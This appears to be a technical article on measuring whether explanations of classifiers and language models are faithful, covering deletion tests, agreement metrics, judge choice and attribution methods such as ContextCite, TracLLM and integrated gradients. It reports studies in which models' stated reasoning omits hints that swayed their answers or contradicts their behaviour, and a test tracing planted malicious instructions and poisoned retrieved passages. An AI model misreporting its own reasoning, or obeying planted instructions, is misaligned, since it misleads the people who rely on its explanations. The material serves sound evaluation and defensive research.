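Sometimes the aim is to check a yes-or-no report about one item, such as "my answer relied on the user's suggestion". Re-running the model once without the item can be misleading, because many language models give varying answers to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore sample four new answers without the suggestion. If the original answer did not follow the suggestion, they call the suggestion non-influential. If it did, they count how many of the new answers also match the suggestion. They call the suggestion influential if at most one matches and non-influential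 if at least three match, and they exclude the case if exactly two match.

Four samples give a coarse measurement. If a model would give the suggested answer half of the time without any suggestion, the chance that exactly two of four samples match is 6/16. The procedure therefore assigns a definite label to the other 62.5% of these borderline cases, and that label is equally likely to be "influential" or "non-influential". In practice the labels were fairly reliable. When annotators reviewed 100 cases in which a trained model's report had disagreed with the label, they questioned only eight of the labels.

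A model's report can omit an influential item or name a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally by averaging the share of influential items named and the share of non-influential items left out. If 20 of 100 items are influential, a model that always answers "none" has a plain accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, the same as for a model that names everything. GPT-5.5 named the user's suggestion in 55% of the cases where the suggestion was influential and 23% of the cases where it was not, which gives ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. None of the eleven frontier models did better.

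Reports should be compared with a simple rule as well as with chance. Zhou and colleagues also scored a rule that labels the suggestion influential whenever the answer agrees with it. The rule uses no knowledge of the model, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.76–0.89, because the models seldom gave a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion had swayed them. Answers that agree with the suggestion are a better test of a report, because the rule labels the suggestion influential for all of them and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.50.

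The procedure measures whether an answer depends on an item, so it misses support that didn't change the answer. A suggestion that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential. Lines that can substitute for each other also count as non-influential, so a selector that correctly named both logging calls in `save_name` would be scored as making two false attributions.

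### Agreement between two selections

Comparing two selections of lines takes almost no time or money, unlike re-running a classifier. *Jaccard overlap* is the number of lines that two selections share, divided by the number of distinct lines across both. In the eight-line example, the selector's pair (3 and 6) and the worst-case pair (3 and 5) share one line out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

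*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes six related measures, based partly on interviews with practitioners about what they regard as disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives formulas for them. *Feature agreement* is the number of shared lines divided by k, the length of each list. It is 0.5 for the two pairs. *Rank agreement* counts a shared line only if it has the same position in both lists. *Sign agreement* counts a shared line only if it pushed the score in the same direction according to both methods.

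*Rank correlation* compares whole orderings. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. For n items without ties, Spearman's version is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If one method ranks three lines in the order 3, 6, 5 and another ranks them in the order 3, 5, 6, the lines' ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

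The overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the input. If two selectors each pick ten lines at random from 100, they share one line on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 1/19, or 0.05. If they pick ten lines each from a function of 20, they share five on average, and the overlap is about 0.33.

Bueno and colleagues compared the ten sentences that language models chose with the ten that a Shapley-based method chose for separately trained classifiers. The mean overlap was 0.085, or between one and two shared sentences, and the mean rank correlation was 0.062. Random picks would reach the same overlap in a transcript of about 64 sentences. In longer transcripts, this overlap would be above chance but still very low.

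Low agreement does not prove that either selection is wrong. For the logging classifier, one selector could pick line 3 and another line 5, and both answers would be fully sufficient despite having no lines in common. Huang and colleagues found strong disagreement between explanations that scored about equally well in deletion tests. They suggest that the tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that every method was mediocre and missed a much better explanation.

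High agreement can mislead too, if both selectors simply pick the lines that look most dangerous.

### Agreement with people

Human highlights mark the evidence for a label, so agreement with them measures plausibility. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, this agreement often diverged from the deletion tests. The clearest case used attention weights, which control how strongly a network draws on each word, to pick out evidence in articles about clinical trials. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human highlights, attention scored 0.506 and random scores got 0.014. Yet deleting the words with the most attention changed the classifier's confidence by −0.002 on average, about the same as deleting random words (−0.001). This classifier performed poorly on its task, so it may have made little use of the evidence that people highlighted.

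Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on the human highlights. In five of six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a neural network and their most accurate classifier, than for the older logistic regression or random forest models. In one example, annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that made two descriptions of a man contradict each other. Given only those words, RoBERTa lost nearly all confidence in "contradiction". The annotators had read the descriptions correctly, but the classifier had not learned to recognise the contradiction from those two words alone.

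An answer key can help judge the classifier. Detection Alignment, a measure for code, compares the lines that drive a detector with the lines that contain the flaw. A low value counts against the detector if the method for finding the influential lines is sound.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, put deletion scores and expert judgement side by side. They trained a classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two methods then extracted the passages behind its predictions. MaRC learns which words to hide so that the remaining text preserves the prediction. ISR tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each case and keeps the combination that changes the prediction most when hidden. The normalised scores were as follows, with higher values better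 in both columns:

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 |

A legal expert then read only the extracts from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that outcome and whether they were enough to establish it. The expert found MaRC's extracts neither supportive nor sufficient in seven cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". A second expert had marked passages in the same cases, usually whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, and the first expert judged these sufficient far more often.

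The expert's verdict shows that the extracts do not justify a legal conclusion, but they could still describe the classifier accurately. The classifier may well respond to section numbers and broken phrases, and an accurate selection would then look senseless to a lawyer. The judgements also did not cover simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps people predict what the classifier will do with other inputs.

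The deletion scores are not conclusive either. MaRC's training objective rewards almost the same properties that the two measures capture, so its high scores are partly a result of how it was trained. The methods also extracted different amounts of text. In the ten cases, MaRC selected 5,183 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 3,959 for the human expert. Namazov and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length with a different test, in which they deleted equal shares of the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier. On this test, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did better than both.

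## When do deletion tests mislead?

A deletion test removes lines from the input and uses the change in the classifier's score to judge whether those lines mattered. But the score can also change because the altered input looks strange, because the edit broke something else, or because the classifier's answers vary from run to run. It can also stay the same when a line does matter. Most of these problems can be partly fixed, although some fixes require more access to the classifier than an outsider has.

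### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole reviews or complete functions has not been trained on texts full of gaps. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that its score for such a text is partly arbitrary. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. A tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask, a symbol that stands for missing text, and subtracting the mask's score from the word's score. If "good" scores 0.9 and the mask scores 0.5, the importance of "good" is 0.4, but if the mask scores 0.8, it is only 0.1. The mask never appeared in the sentiment data, so its score comes from the network's random starting weights and its designers' choices.

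Earlier critics argued that nobody can tell whether a score drops because information was lost or because the edited input is odd. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is clear for a single trained classifier, because the tester changed the input and the output changed. They worry that people interpret the result as showing what the classifier learned to treat as evidence, when it partly reflects random factors.

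The severity of the problem depends on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and used the classifier's remaining accuracy to measure how unusual the altered text was for it. Masking words, or blocking the network's attention to them, lowered accuracy least. Cutting the words out entirely lowered it by up to 4.7 percentage points more. Averaging over realistic substitutes was often more than ten points worse than the best method, but accuracy may be a flawed measure here, because a realistic substitute can carry evidence for another label and so lower accuracy even if the text looks normal.

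Their remedy is to train the classifier on damaged inputs as well. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but many of its words removed at random. This raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on intact inputs by 0.7 points on average.

Retraining also changed the deletion scores. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best selections from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 with the ordinary classifier and 0.32 with the retrained one. Much of the 0.56 may therefore reflect deletions that happened to confuse the classifier. However, retraining produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help an auditor who must explain one already in use. Users of a commercial language model also usually can't retrain it this way.

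Deletion tests are especially likely to mislead when they are used to compare classifiers. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked words in order of importance until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words masked by that point. Two classifiers of toxic Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa, were almost equally accurate, yet BERT's fidelity was 30.4 and RoBERTa's was 11.8. Even BERT's label changed only after about 70% of a comment's words had been masked, on average, and by then the input barely resembled a comment.

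The scores can become erratic. The classifier was 99.1% confident that a fragment of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", was positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. In short reviews, masking two important words moved the classifier's internal representation of the text far from those of the training texts. Crothers and colleagues recommend calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They recommend using it to compare explanations of one classifier, but not to rank different classifiers.

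### Edits that break code

Deletion tests have a problem with code that they don't have with reviews, because lines of code depend on one another. Deleting line 2 of `save_name`, which declares `buf`, leaves lines 4 and 6 referring to an unknown name. If the score changes, the classifier may have relied on the buffer's size or may be reacting to code that can't compile. Deleting line 4, the unchecked copy, leaves a function that compiles but passes uninitialised memory to `store`, which is another flaw. A competent detector could therefore keep the label "vulnerable", and the test would wrongly suggest that it had ignored line 4.

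Other edits avoid some of these problems, but they answer different questions.

| Edit to `save_name` | Effect on the code | What a fall in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete line 2 | `buf` is undeclared and later lines move up | Reliance on the declaration, or a reaction to broken code |
| Leave line 2 blank | `buf` is undeclared but later lines keep their positions | The same, without the effect of moving lines |
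| Replace line 3 with the neutral statement `(void)0;` | The function compiles and still has its flaw | Reliance on the logging call, or a reaction to an unusual statement |
| Rewrite line 4 as a loop that copies the same bytes | The function behaves as before | Reliance on the wording, such as the name `memcpy` |
| Apply the patch: insert `if (n > sizeof buf) return -1;` above line 4 | The flaw disappears and every original line remains | Recognition of the missing check, or a reaction to the added text |

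Patching the function comes closest to testing whether a classifier recognises the flaw, but it does not show which existing lines the classifier uses. The logging classifier would still return 0.9 for the patched function.

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, shrink a function step by step while its label stays the same, and only show the classifier versions that compile and contain no new bugs. A separate code analyser then checks whether the original flaw remains. The compile check rules out broken syntax, but a classifier can also react strangely to valid code. In one of their examples, a detector with a nearly perfect benchmark score (an F1 of 99 out of 100) correctly flagged a snippet that wrote past the end of an array. Adding the harmless assignment `a = 43;` after the faulty write changed the label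 to "non-buggy".

A tester needs to know how much the score moves when an edit changes nothing important. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes 48,182 variants of 23,144 functions, made by edits such as reversing a comparison or converting a loop without changing what the code does. Most of the vulnerability detectors tested performed worse on the variants. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses even milder edits, including extra spaces, extra line breaks and code inside an `if (0)` block that never runs. Applying edits like these to lines outside the selection measures this background movement. If they typically move the score by 0.2, a fall of 0.2 after a deletion is weak evidence of influence.

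A test can also replace tokens with realistic code instead of deleting them. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) hide a few tokens and have a language model fill the gap with plausible code. In one example, a classifier predicts whether a code change will slow a program down. Replacing the call `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the warning, which points the programmer to that call. Replacing a return value with `await 5` could also remove the warning, but only because the result is nonsense. Engineers they consulted also objected to edits that renamed a class in only one place, so the method changes every occurrence together.

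Even a natural replacement compares the original with only one alternative. If `genSimple` is itself a strong sign of fast code, the change in output reflects the effect of adding `genSimple` as well as that of removing `genHandle`. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) requires an edit to change only one specific property of a program, but then relaxes this to a minimal set of properties because edits to code rarely affect just one.

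### Lines that hide one another

Redundancy misleads testers even when every edit is clean. In `save_name`, either logging call is enough to keep the score at 0.9, so deleting just one doesn't lower it. Edin and colleagues show how redundancy also distorts the score of a perfect ranking. They use two artificial classifiers, each with one pair of inputs worth 0.7 and another worth 0.3. In one classifier, either input in a pair is enough to add the pair's full value, while the other classifier requires both.

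Deleting the inputs in the best possible order gives cumulative falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 for the first classifier, which average 0.6. For the second, the falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925. Both rankings are ideal, but the first gets a much lower average because the first classifier has inputs that can substitute for each other.

Deleting lines in groups can uncover the dependence. Cito and colleagues search for explanations in which the prediction changes only when two separate edits are made together. But a 100-line function has 4,950 pairs of lines, and testing them all would still miss three interchangeable lines. Shrinking the input doesn't solve the problem either. With the logging classifier, it would keep one logging call and discard the other, which would then look irrelevant.

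### Classifiers that barely respond

Some classifiers hardly change their output no matter what the tester removes. On the toxic-comment task, RoBERTa kept its original label for 86% of comments even as Crothers and colleagues masked every word in turn, while BERT did so for 9%. More than 90% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's stability may therefore be a strength, but it counts as a failure of the explanation in the fidelity score.

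Deletion tests can also mislead on code. Deleting lines from a safe function rarely creates evidence of a vulnerability, unless one of the lines was a safeguard such as a bounds check. When a label means "nothing found", adding suspicious lines may reveal more than deleting existing ones.

A deletion can also have a large effect that looks small because the classifier's score is close to 1. When the score falls from 0.999 to 0.990, the odds of the other label rise about tenfold. Testers who can see exact probabilities can measure the change in the log odds instead of the change in the score.

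Dividing the fall in score by the largest possible fall makes small effects easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise. If deleting the best selection lowers the score by 0.02 and deleting the tested one lowers it by 0.01, the normalised result is 50%, although random fluctuation could account for the whole 0.01. Normalising also doesn't remove every difference between classifiers. On long business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that their best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one classifier and 0.44 for another. They suspect that the second classifier fits the method's assumptions less well, but they did not test this. Testers should therefore report the unnormalised range too, and set aside inputs where no deletion has a measurable effect.

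### Random variation in prompted models

A prompted language model may give different labels to identical inputs. Suppose it labels a function "vulnerable" in 90% of runs and deleting a line has no effect. If the tester runs each version once, the two labels will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If deleting the line instead lowers the rate to 70%, they will differ with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. A single changed label is therefore weak evidence that the line affected the decision.

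With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two rates, which is its typical random error, is

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n) = √(0.30 / n)

Ten runs of each version give a standard error of 0.17, nearly as large as the true difference of 0.20. Thirty runs reduce it to 0.10. The usual 5% significance test requires an observed difference of about two standard errors, so with thirty runs it would detect the change only about half of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

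n = 0.30 × (2.8 / 0.20)² ≈ 59

The tester therefore needs about 60 runs of each version. Checking every line of a 20-line function means testing the original and 20 versions with one line deleted, which takes 21 × 60 = 1,260 runs. Even if no line mattered, on average one of the twenty would appear influential at the 5% significance level.

Large effects take fewer repeats to detect. Zhou and colleagues' four-answer rule suits such effects, but it would usually miss a fall from 90% to 70% in the rate at which answers match the suggestion. At 70%, at least three of the four answers still match about 65% of the time, so the rule classes the suggestion as non-influential.

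Studies of many functions can run each version fewer times if they report the average signed change, because random rises and falls tend to cancel. They don't cancel in a flip rate. In the example, a deletion with no effect would still produce a flip rate of 18%, so testers should compare each flip rate with the flip rate between repeated runs of the unaltered input.

Setting the model to always choose its most likely answer reduces the variation, but it also hides a fall in a label's probability from 90% to 70%, because that label is still the most likely. Reading that probability directly is better where the provider allows it.

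### The choice of judge

When an explanation is free text, someone must decide whether it names the cause that the test found. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined 10,276 cases in which one of twelve open-weight models changed its answer to match a misleading hint. Three methods judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Method | Reasoning judged to acknowledge the hint |
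|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The patterns, then a vote by three language models on cases without a match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 69.7% |

The first figure is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the patterns alone. This doesn't affect the gap between the other two methods, which was widest for hints that presented the wrong answer as someone's opinion. Among these 2,034 cases, the combined method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method found one, and in two cases only Claude did.

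The methods applied different standards. A model might write that a professor suggested B and that its own analysis of the chemistry also led to B. The patterns counted this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Claude tended to reject such cases because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. The choice of standard affected the rankings. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

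Two methods can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing about individual cases. For hints involving a grader, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%, but the methods disagreed on about 19% of cases. Young had no human labels to show which method was right, and recommends publishing the judge's full instructions and reporting a range from at least two methods.

A narrower answer format leaves the judge less to interpret, and answers given as line numbers need no judge. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to judge the "RELIED ON" statements, and it agreed closely with two human annotators (0.89–0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

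Even a judge that perfectly detected whether a model mentions a hint would measure only part of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that this test checks whether the model reports one cause that the researcher planted. A model can omit the hint and still describe other parts of its reasoning accurately, or mention a hint that did not drive its answer.

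### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. They base the objection on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind such tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. One language model can give different answers and explanations on repeated runs, which makes this hard to apply.
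- A model decides alike on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Language models can react to changes as small as a missing comma, so inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar to the model.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. A language model may instead answer from what it learned in training, and can still predict a sentiment after every emotional word has gone. It may also refuse to answer a damaged input.

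A deletion test can still measure whether a model's answers depend on a line, even though these are good reasons to doubt that it reveals the model's internal reasoning. Zhou and colleagues define influence as a property of the model's behaviour when the input varies, and state that it does not measure internal reliance. Under this definition, repeated runs account for randomness in the answers, and control edits show how much the model reacts to trivial changes. An unchanged answer is also a finding, because it shows that the model didn't need the deleted input for that answer.

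Herrewijnen and colleagues say that an explanation is unfaithful if the prediction survives the removal of the words it credits. This criterion is too strict when the input contains redundant evidence, as the logging classifier shows. They also want researchers to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Researchers therefore still need some test of whether the prediction depends on the credited words.

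It need not involve damaged inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar real case. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other language models then predict its answer for a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

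(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about behaviour.

The test also exposed clear failures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, contradicting that explanation.

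Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a handful of features and two possible answers. Long functions rarely have such close neighbours, although the versions of a function before and after a patch are one natural pair. The score also applies to the whole explanation, so it doesn't show which line was responsible. The method is a useful check on deletion tests but can't replace them when the question is about particular lines.

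### A checklist for a sound test

1. Before seeing any results, decide which output to measure, how to alter the input and how many lines the selector may name.
2. Apply the same edit to random lines of matching number and length.
3. Use at least two kinds of replacement. For code, check that each version compiles and has no new flaw, and measure the effect of edits that preserve behaviour.
4. Remove the selected lines together as well as singly, and also test them on their own.
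5. Report the scores for the full input, the empty input and the best selection that a search can find.
6. Rerun the unaltered input to measure random variation, then choose enough repeats to detect the smallest change of interest.
7. Ask for line numbers where possible. If the explanation is free text, use two judges, publish their instructions and check a sample by hand.
8. Compare selectors on the same classifier and the same inputs, and do not use their scores to rank different classifiers.

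## How can influential lines be found without asking the model?

Randomly chosen lines are an easy baseline for a language model's selection to beat. Attribution methods are a harder one, because they score each line from the classifier's outputs or internal values. Some only run the classifier on altered inputs, so they work with any model that returns a score. Others need the network's weights and activations, which the providers of most commercial models do not release.

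### Methods that remove lines

Leave-one-out influence is the simplest of these scores, but it gives 0 to both logging calls in `save_name` because either can replace the other. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. One common version adds the lines to an empty input in random order, putting each line in its original position. It runs the classifier after each addition, credits the added line with the change in output, and averages each line's credit over several random orders.

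In a single shuffle, whichever logging call comes first gets the full credit of 0.8 and the other gets nothing, although the true value for each is 0.4. With ten shuffles, the estimate for each call has a standard error of 0.8 × √(0.25/10), or about 0.13, so two equally important lines can easily end up far apart in the ranking.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use random deletions and a regression instead. Their method traces a statement written by a language model back to sentences in its prompt. For a prompted classifier, the statement would be the label. The method makes random copies of the input, keeping each sentence with probability ½, and records the probability p of the original statement for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the log odds:

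ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure, called the lasso, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. It can therefore fit more weights than there are runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

The shortcut depends on only a few sentences mattering, which was usually true in the texts tested. A sentence counted as mattering if removing it alone changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In 95% of cases, at most 11 sentences met this threshold for news summaries and at most 6 for questions about Wikipedia articles.

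With enough copies and a negligible penalty, the method would give both logging calls a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, and every other line 0, so it finds the right lines where leave-one-out finds none. But its formula predicts scores of 0.96 with both calls, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, while the true scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The predictions are wrong because a sum of weights cannot represent the rule that either call is enough. The classifier that needs both calls would get the same two weights.

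### Methods that read the network

*Integrated gradients* add up the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x₀ to the real input x. The score for input i, as Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes it, is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα

If a network outputs the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are 1, then both gradients are 0 because the output has stopped rising. But along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so averaging over the path gives each input a score of ½. The scores add up to the full change in output, a property called *completeness*.

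In a language model, the inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and the baseline is often all zeros. Software approximates the integral in steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

Completeness failed badly when Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly along the path, and the gradient does not capture those jumps. At 200 steps, the scores missed the true change in output by a median of 47%. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced this to 17%. Incomplete scores can still rank inputs usefully. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the ranking beat random orders for 91% of the tokens it was meant to explain.

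*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. The total stays the same all the way back to the tokens. There are several rules for the division, partly because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes the proportions extremely large. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups this method with the gradient methods and warns that their local linear approximations may accumulate errors in deep networks.

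Attention weights take the least extra computation to obtain, because the network already computes them. A language model has many *attention heads*, each with its own weights on the earlier tokens, and the simplest score averages a token's weight over all heads and layers. A high weight means that a head drew heavily on a token, but the information may not have changed the answer. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

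### From token scores to line scores

Gradient and attention methods score individual tokens, so a tester who wants a score for each line has to combine the token scores, usually by adding them. This suits integrated gradients, because the sum is the line's share of the total change in the model's output, and positive and negative scores can cancel. Attention weights and gradient magnitudes are never negative, so small errors accumulate with every token.

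Suppose the deciding token in an eight-token logging call scores 0.20 and every irrelevant token scores 0.01. Summing the token scores gives the logging call 0.20 + 7 × 0.01 = 0.27, while a 40-token comment that the classifier ignores gets 0.40 and ranks first. Averaging instead gives the call 0.034 and the comment 0.01, which ranks them correctly. But a closing brace on its own line would then rank first if its single token scored 0.04. Deleting whole lines avoids the summing problem, although deleting a long line still removes more text.

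### The cost

Leave-one-out takes 61 runs for a 60-line function, including one on the original. Testing every pair of lines takes another 1,770 runs. If a prompted classifier's answers vary so much that each version of the function needs 60 runs, these counts rise to 3,660 and 106,200.

| Method | Cost for 60 lines, before repeats | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 61 runs | Score |
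| All pairs | 1,770 runs, plus the original | Score |
| Shapley sampling, 10 shuffles | About 600 runs | Score |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs in its published tests | Score |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward passes | Weights |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass | Weights |
| Average attention | One forward pass | Attention weights |

Three newer methods reduce the computation in different ways. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. It scores a line by multiplying each head's attention to the line by that head's learned coefficient and adding the results. To learn the coefficients, the researchers deleted random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new input then took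 less than half the time of one forward pass. After about 2,000 inputs, AT2 has used less computation in total, including training, than 32 ContextCite runs per input would.

AT2 performed as well as regressions fitted separately to each example using many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general dataset as when learned from the task itself. However, they must be learned separately for each classifier.

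*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for a fixed number of passages, K, by eliminating groups. It divides the input into more than K groups, scores each with a method such as Shapley sampling, and keeps the K highest-scoring groups. It then splits those in half and repeats until each group contains one passage. Finding five lines among 60 takes at most 38 group scores in four rounds. Among 1,000 lines it takes at most 78, so the method saves more scoring on longer inputs.

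The search can discard a group too early if its lines only matter together with lines elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with exact Shapley values in two cases, provided K is at least the number of responsible passages. In the first case, any one of the responsible passages is enough to produce the output, and in the second, all of them are necessary. The two logging classifiers are examples of these cases. The proof does not cover a classifier that responds to either line 3 or lines 5 and 6 together.

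*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a method that starts with large units such as paragraphs and splits only the most important ones into sentences, phrases or words. For a 60-line function in six blocks of ten, leave-one-out could test the six blocks and then the 20 lines of the top two, which takes 27 runs including the original. But if the two logging calls were in different blocks, neither block would appear to matter. MExGen can also use versions of LIME and SHAP that delete a few units at once, and the number of runs they need grows in proportion to the number of units. When a model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original.

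### How well do they work?

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find malicious passages planted to make Llama-3.1-8B answer incorrectly. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document. In another, they added five misleading texts per question to a database from which the model received 50 passages. The table gives precision, the share of identified passages that were malicious, and the average time per case.

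| Method | Long documents | Time | Retrieved passages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.89 | 144 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.87 | 2 s |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.83 | 180 s |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.82 | 152 s |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 2 s | 0.74 | 1 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.24 | 33 s |
| Gradient size | 0.06 | 9 s | 0.11 | 2 s |

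Leave-one-out failed because deleting one malicious passage usually left four others. Running the model on each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation, because any one of the planted passages could produce the wrong answer. This method would do worse if the answer depended on combining two passages, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Another problem with using it on code is that a single line is a very unusual input.

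The model's own citations scored much higher on retrieved passages than on planted instructions, where they scored 0.22. The low score is partly due to the wording of the prompt. The model was asked which texts supported the answer, and a command to output a particular answer is not evidence for that answer.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen more directly with self-explanations. They had two language models summarise news articles and rank numbered parts of each article by their importance to the summary. They then deleted the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where higher is better. C-LIME is MExGen's version of LIME. The first measure in the table is the model's probability of writing the original summary, and the second is a separate model's estimate of how well the new summary matches the original.

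| Articles and model | Measure | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, Granite-3.3 | Probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM, Granite-3.3 | Similarity | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM, DeepSeek-V3 | Similarity | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite-3.3 | Probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite-3.3 | Similarity | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3 | Similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

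C-LIME beat the self-explanations every time, but the ranking by DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, tied with leave-one-out on one set of articles. MExGen also had an advantage because it chose parts using the same measure later used to grade them, while the language models had no access to that measure. A fairer comparison would grade both with a measure that neither had used.

### Why their scores are not ground truth

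Zhang and colleagues built a test in which the relevant text is known. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated passage and asked the model for the password. They then measured what share of each method's total score fell on the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions. The rest of the text should have received almost none of the score.

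All seven existing methods tested gave most of their score to irrelevant text, often to punctuation and common words such as "the". AT2 did best at 1,000 tokens with Llama-2-7B, but it gave only 21% of its score to relevant text, and 6.6% at 4,000 tokens. Relevant text made up 7.5% of the input at 1,000 tokens and 1.9% at 4,000, so a method that scored every token equally would have given it those shares.

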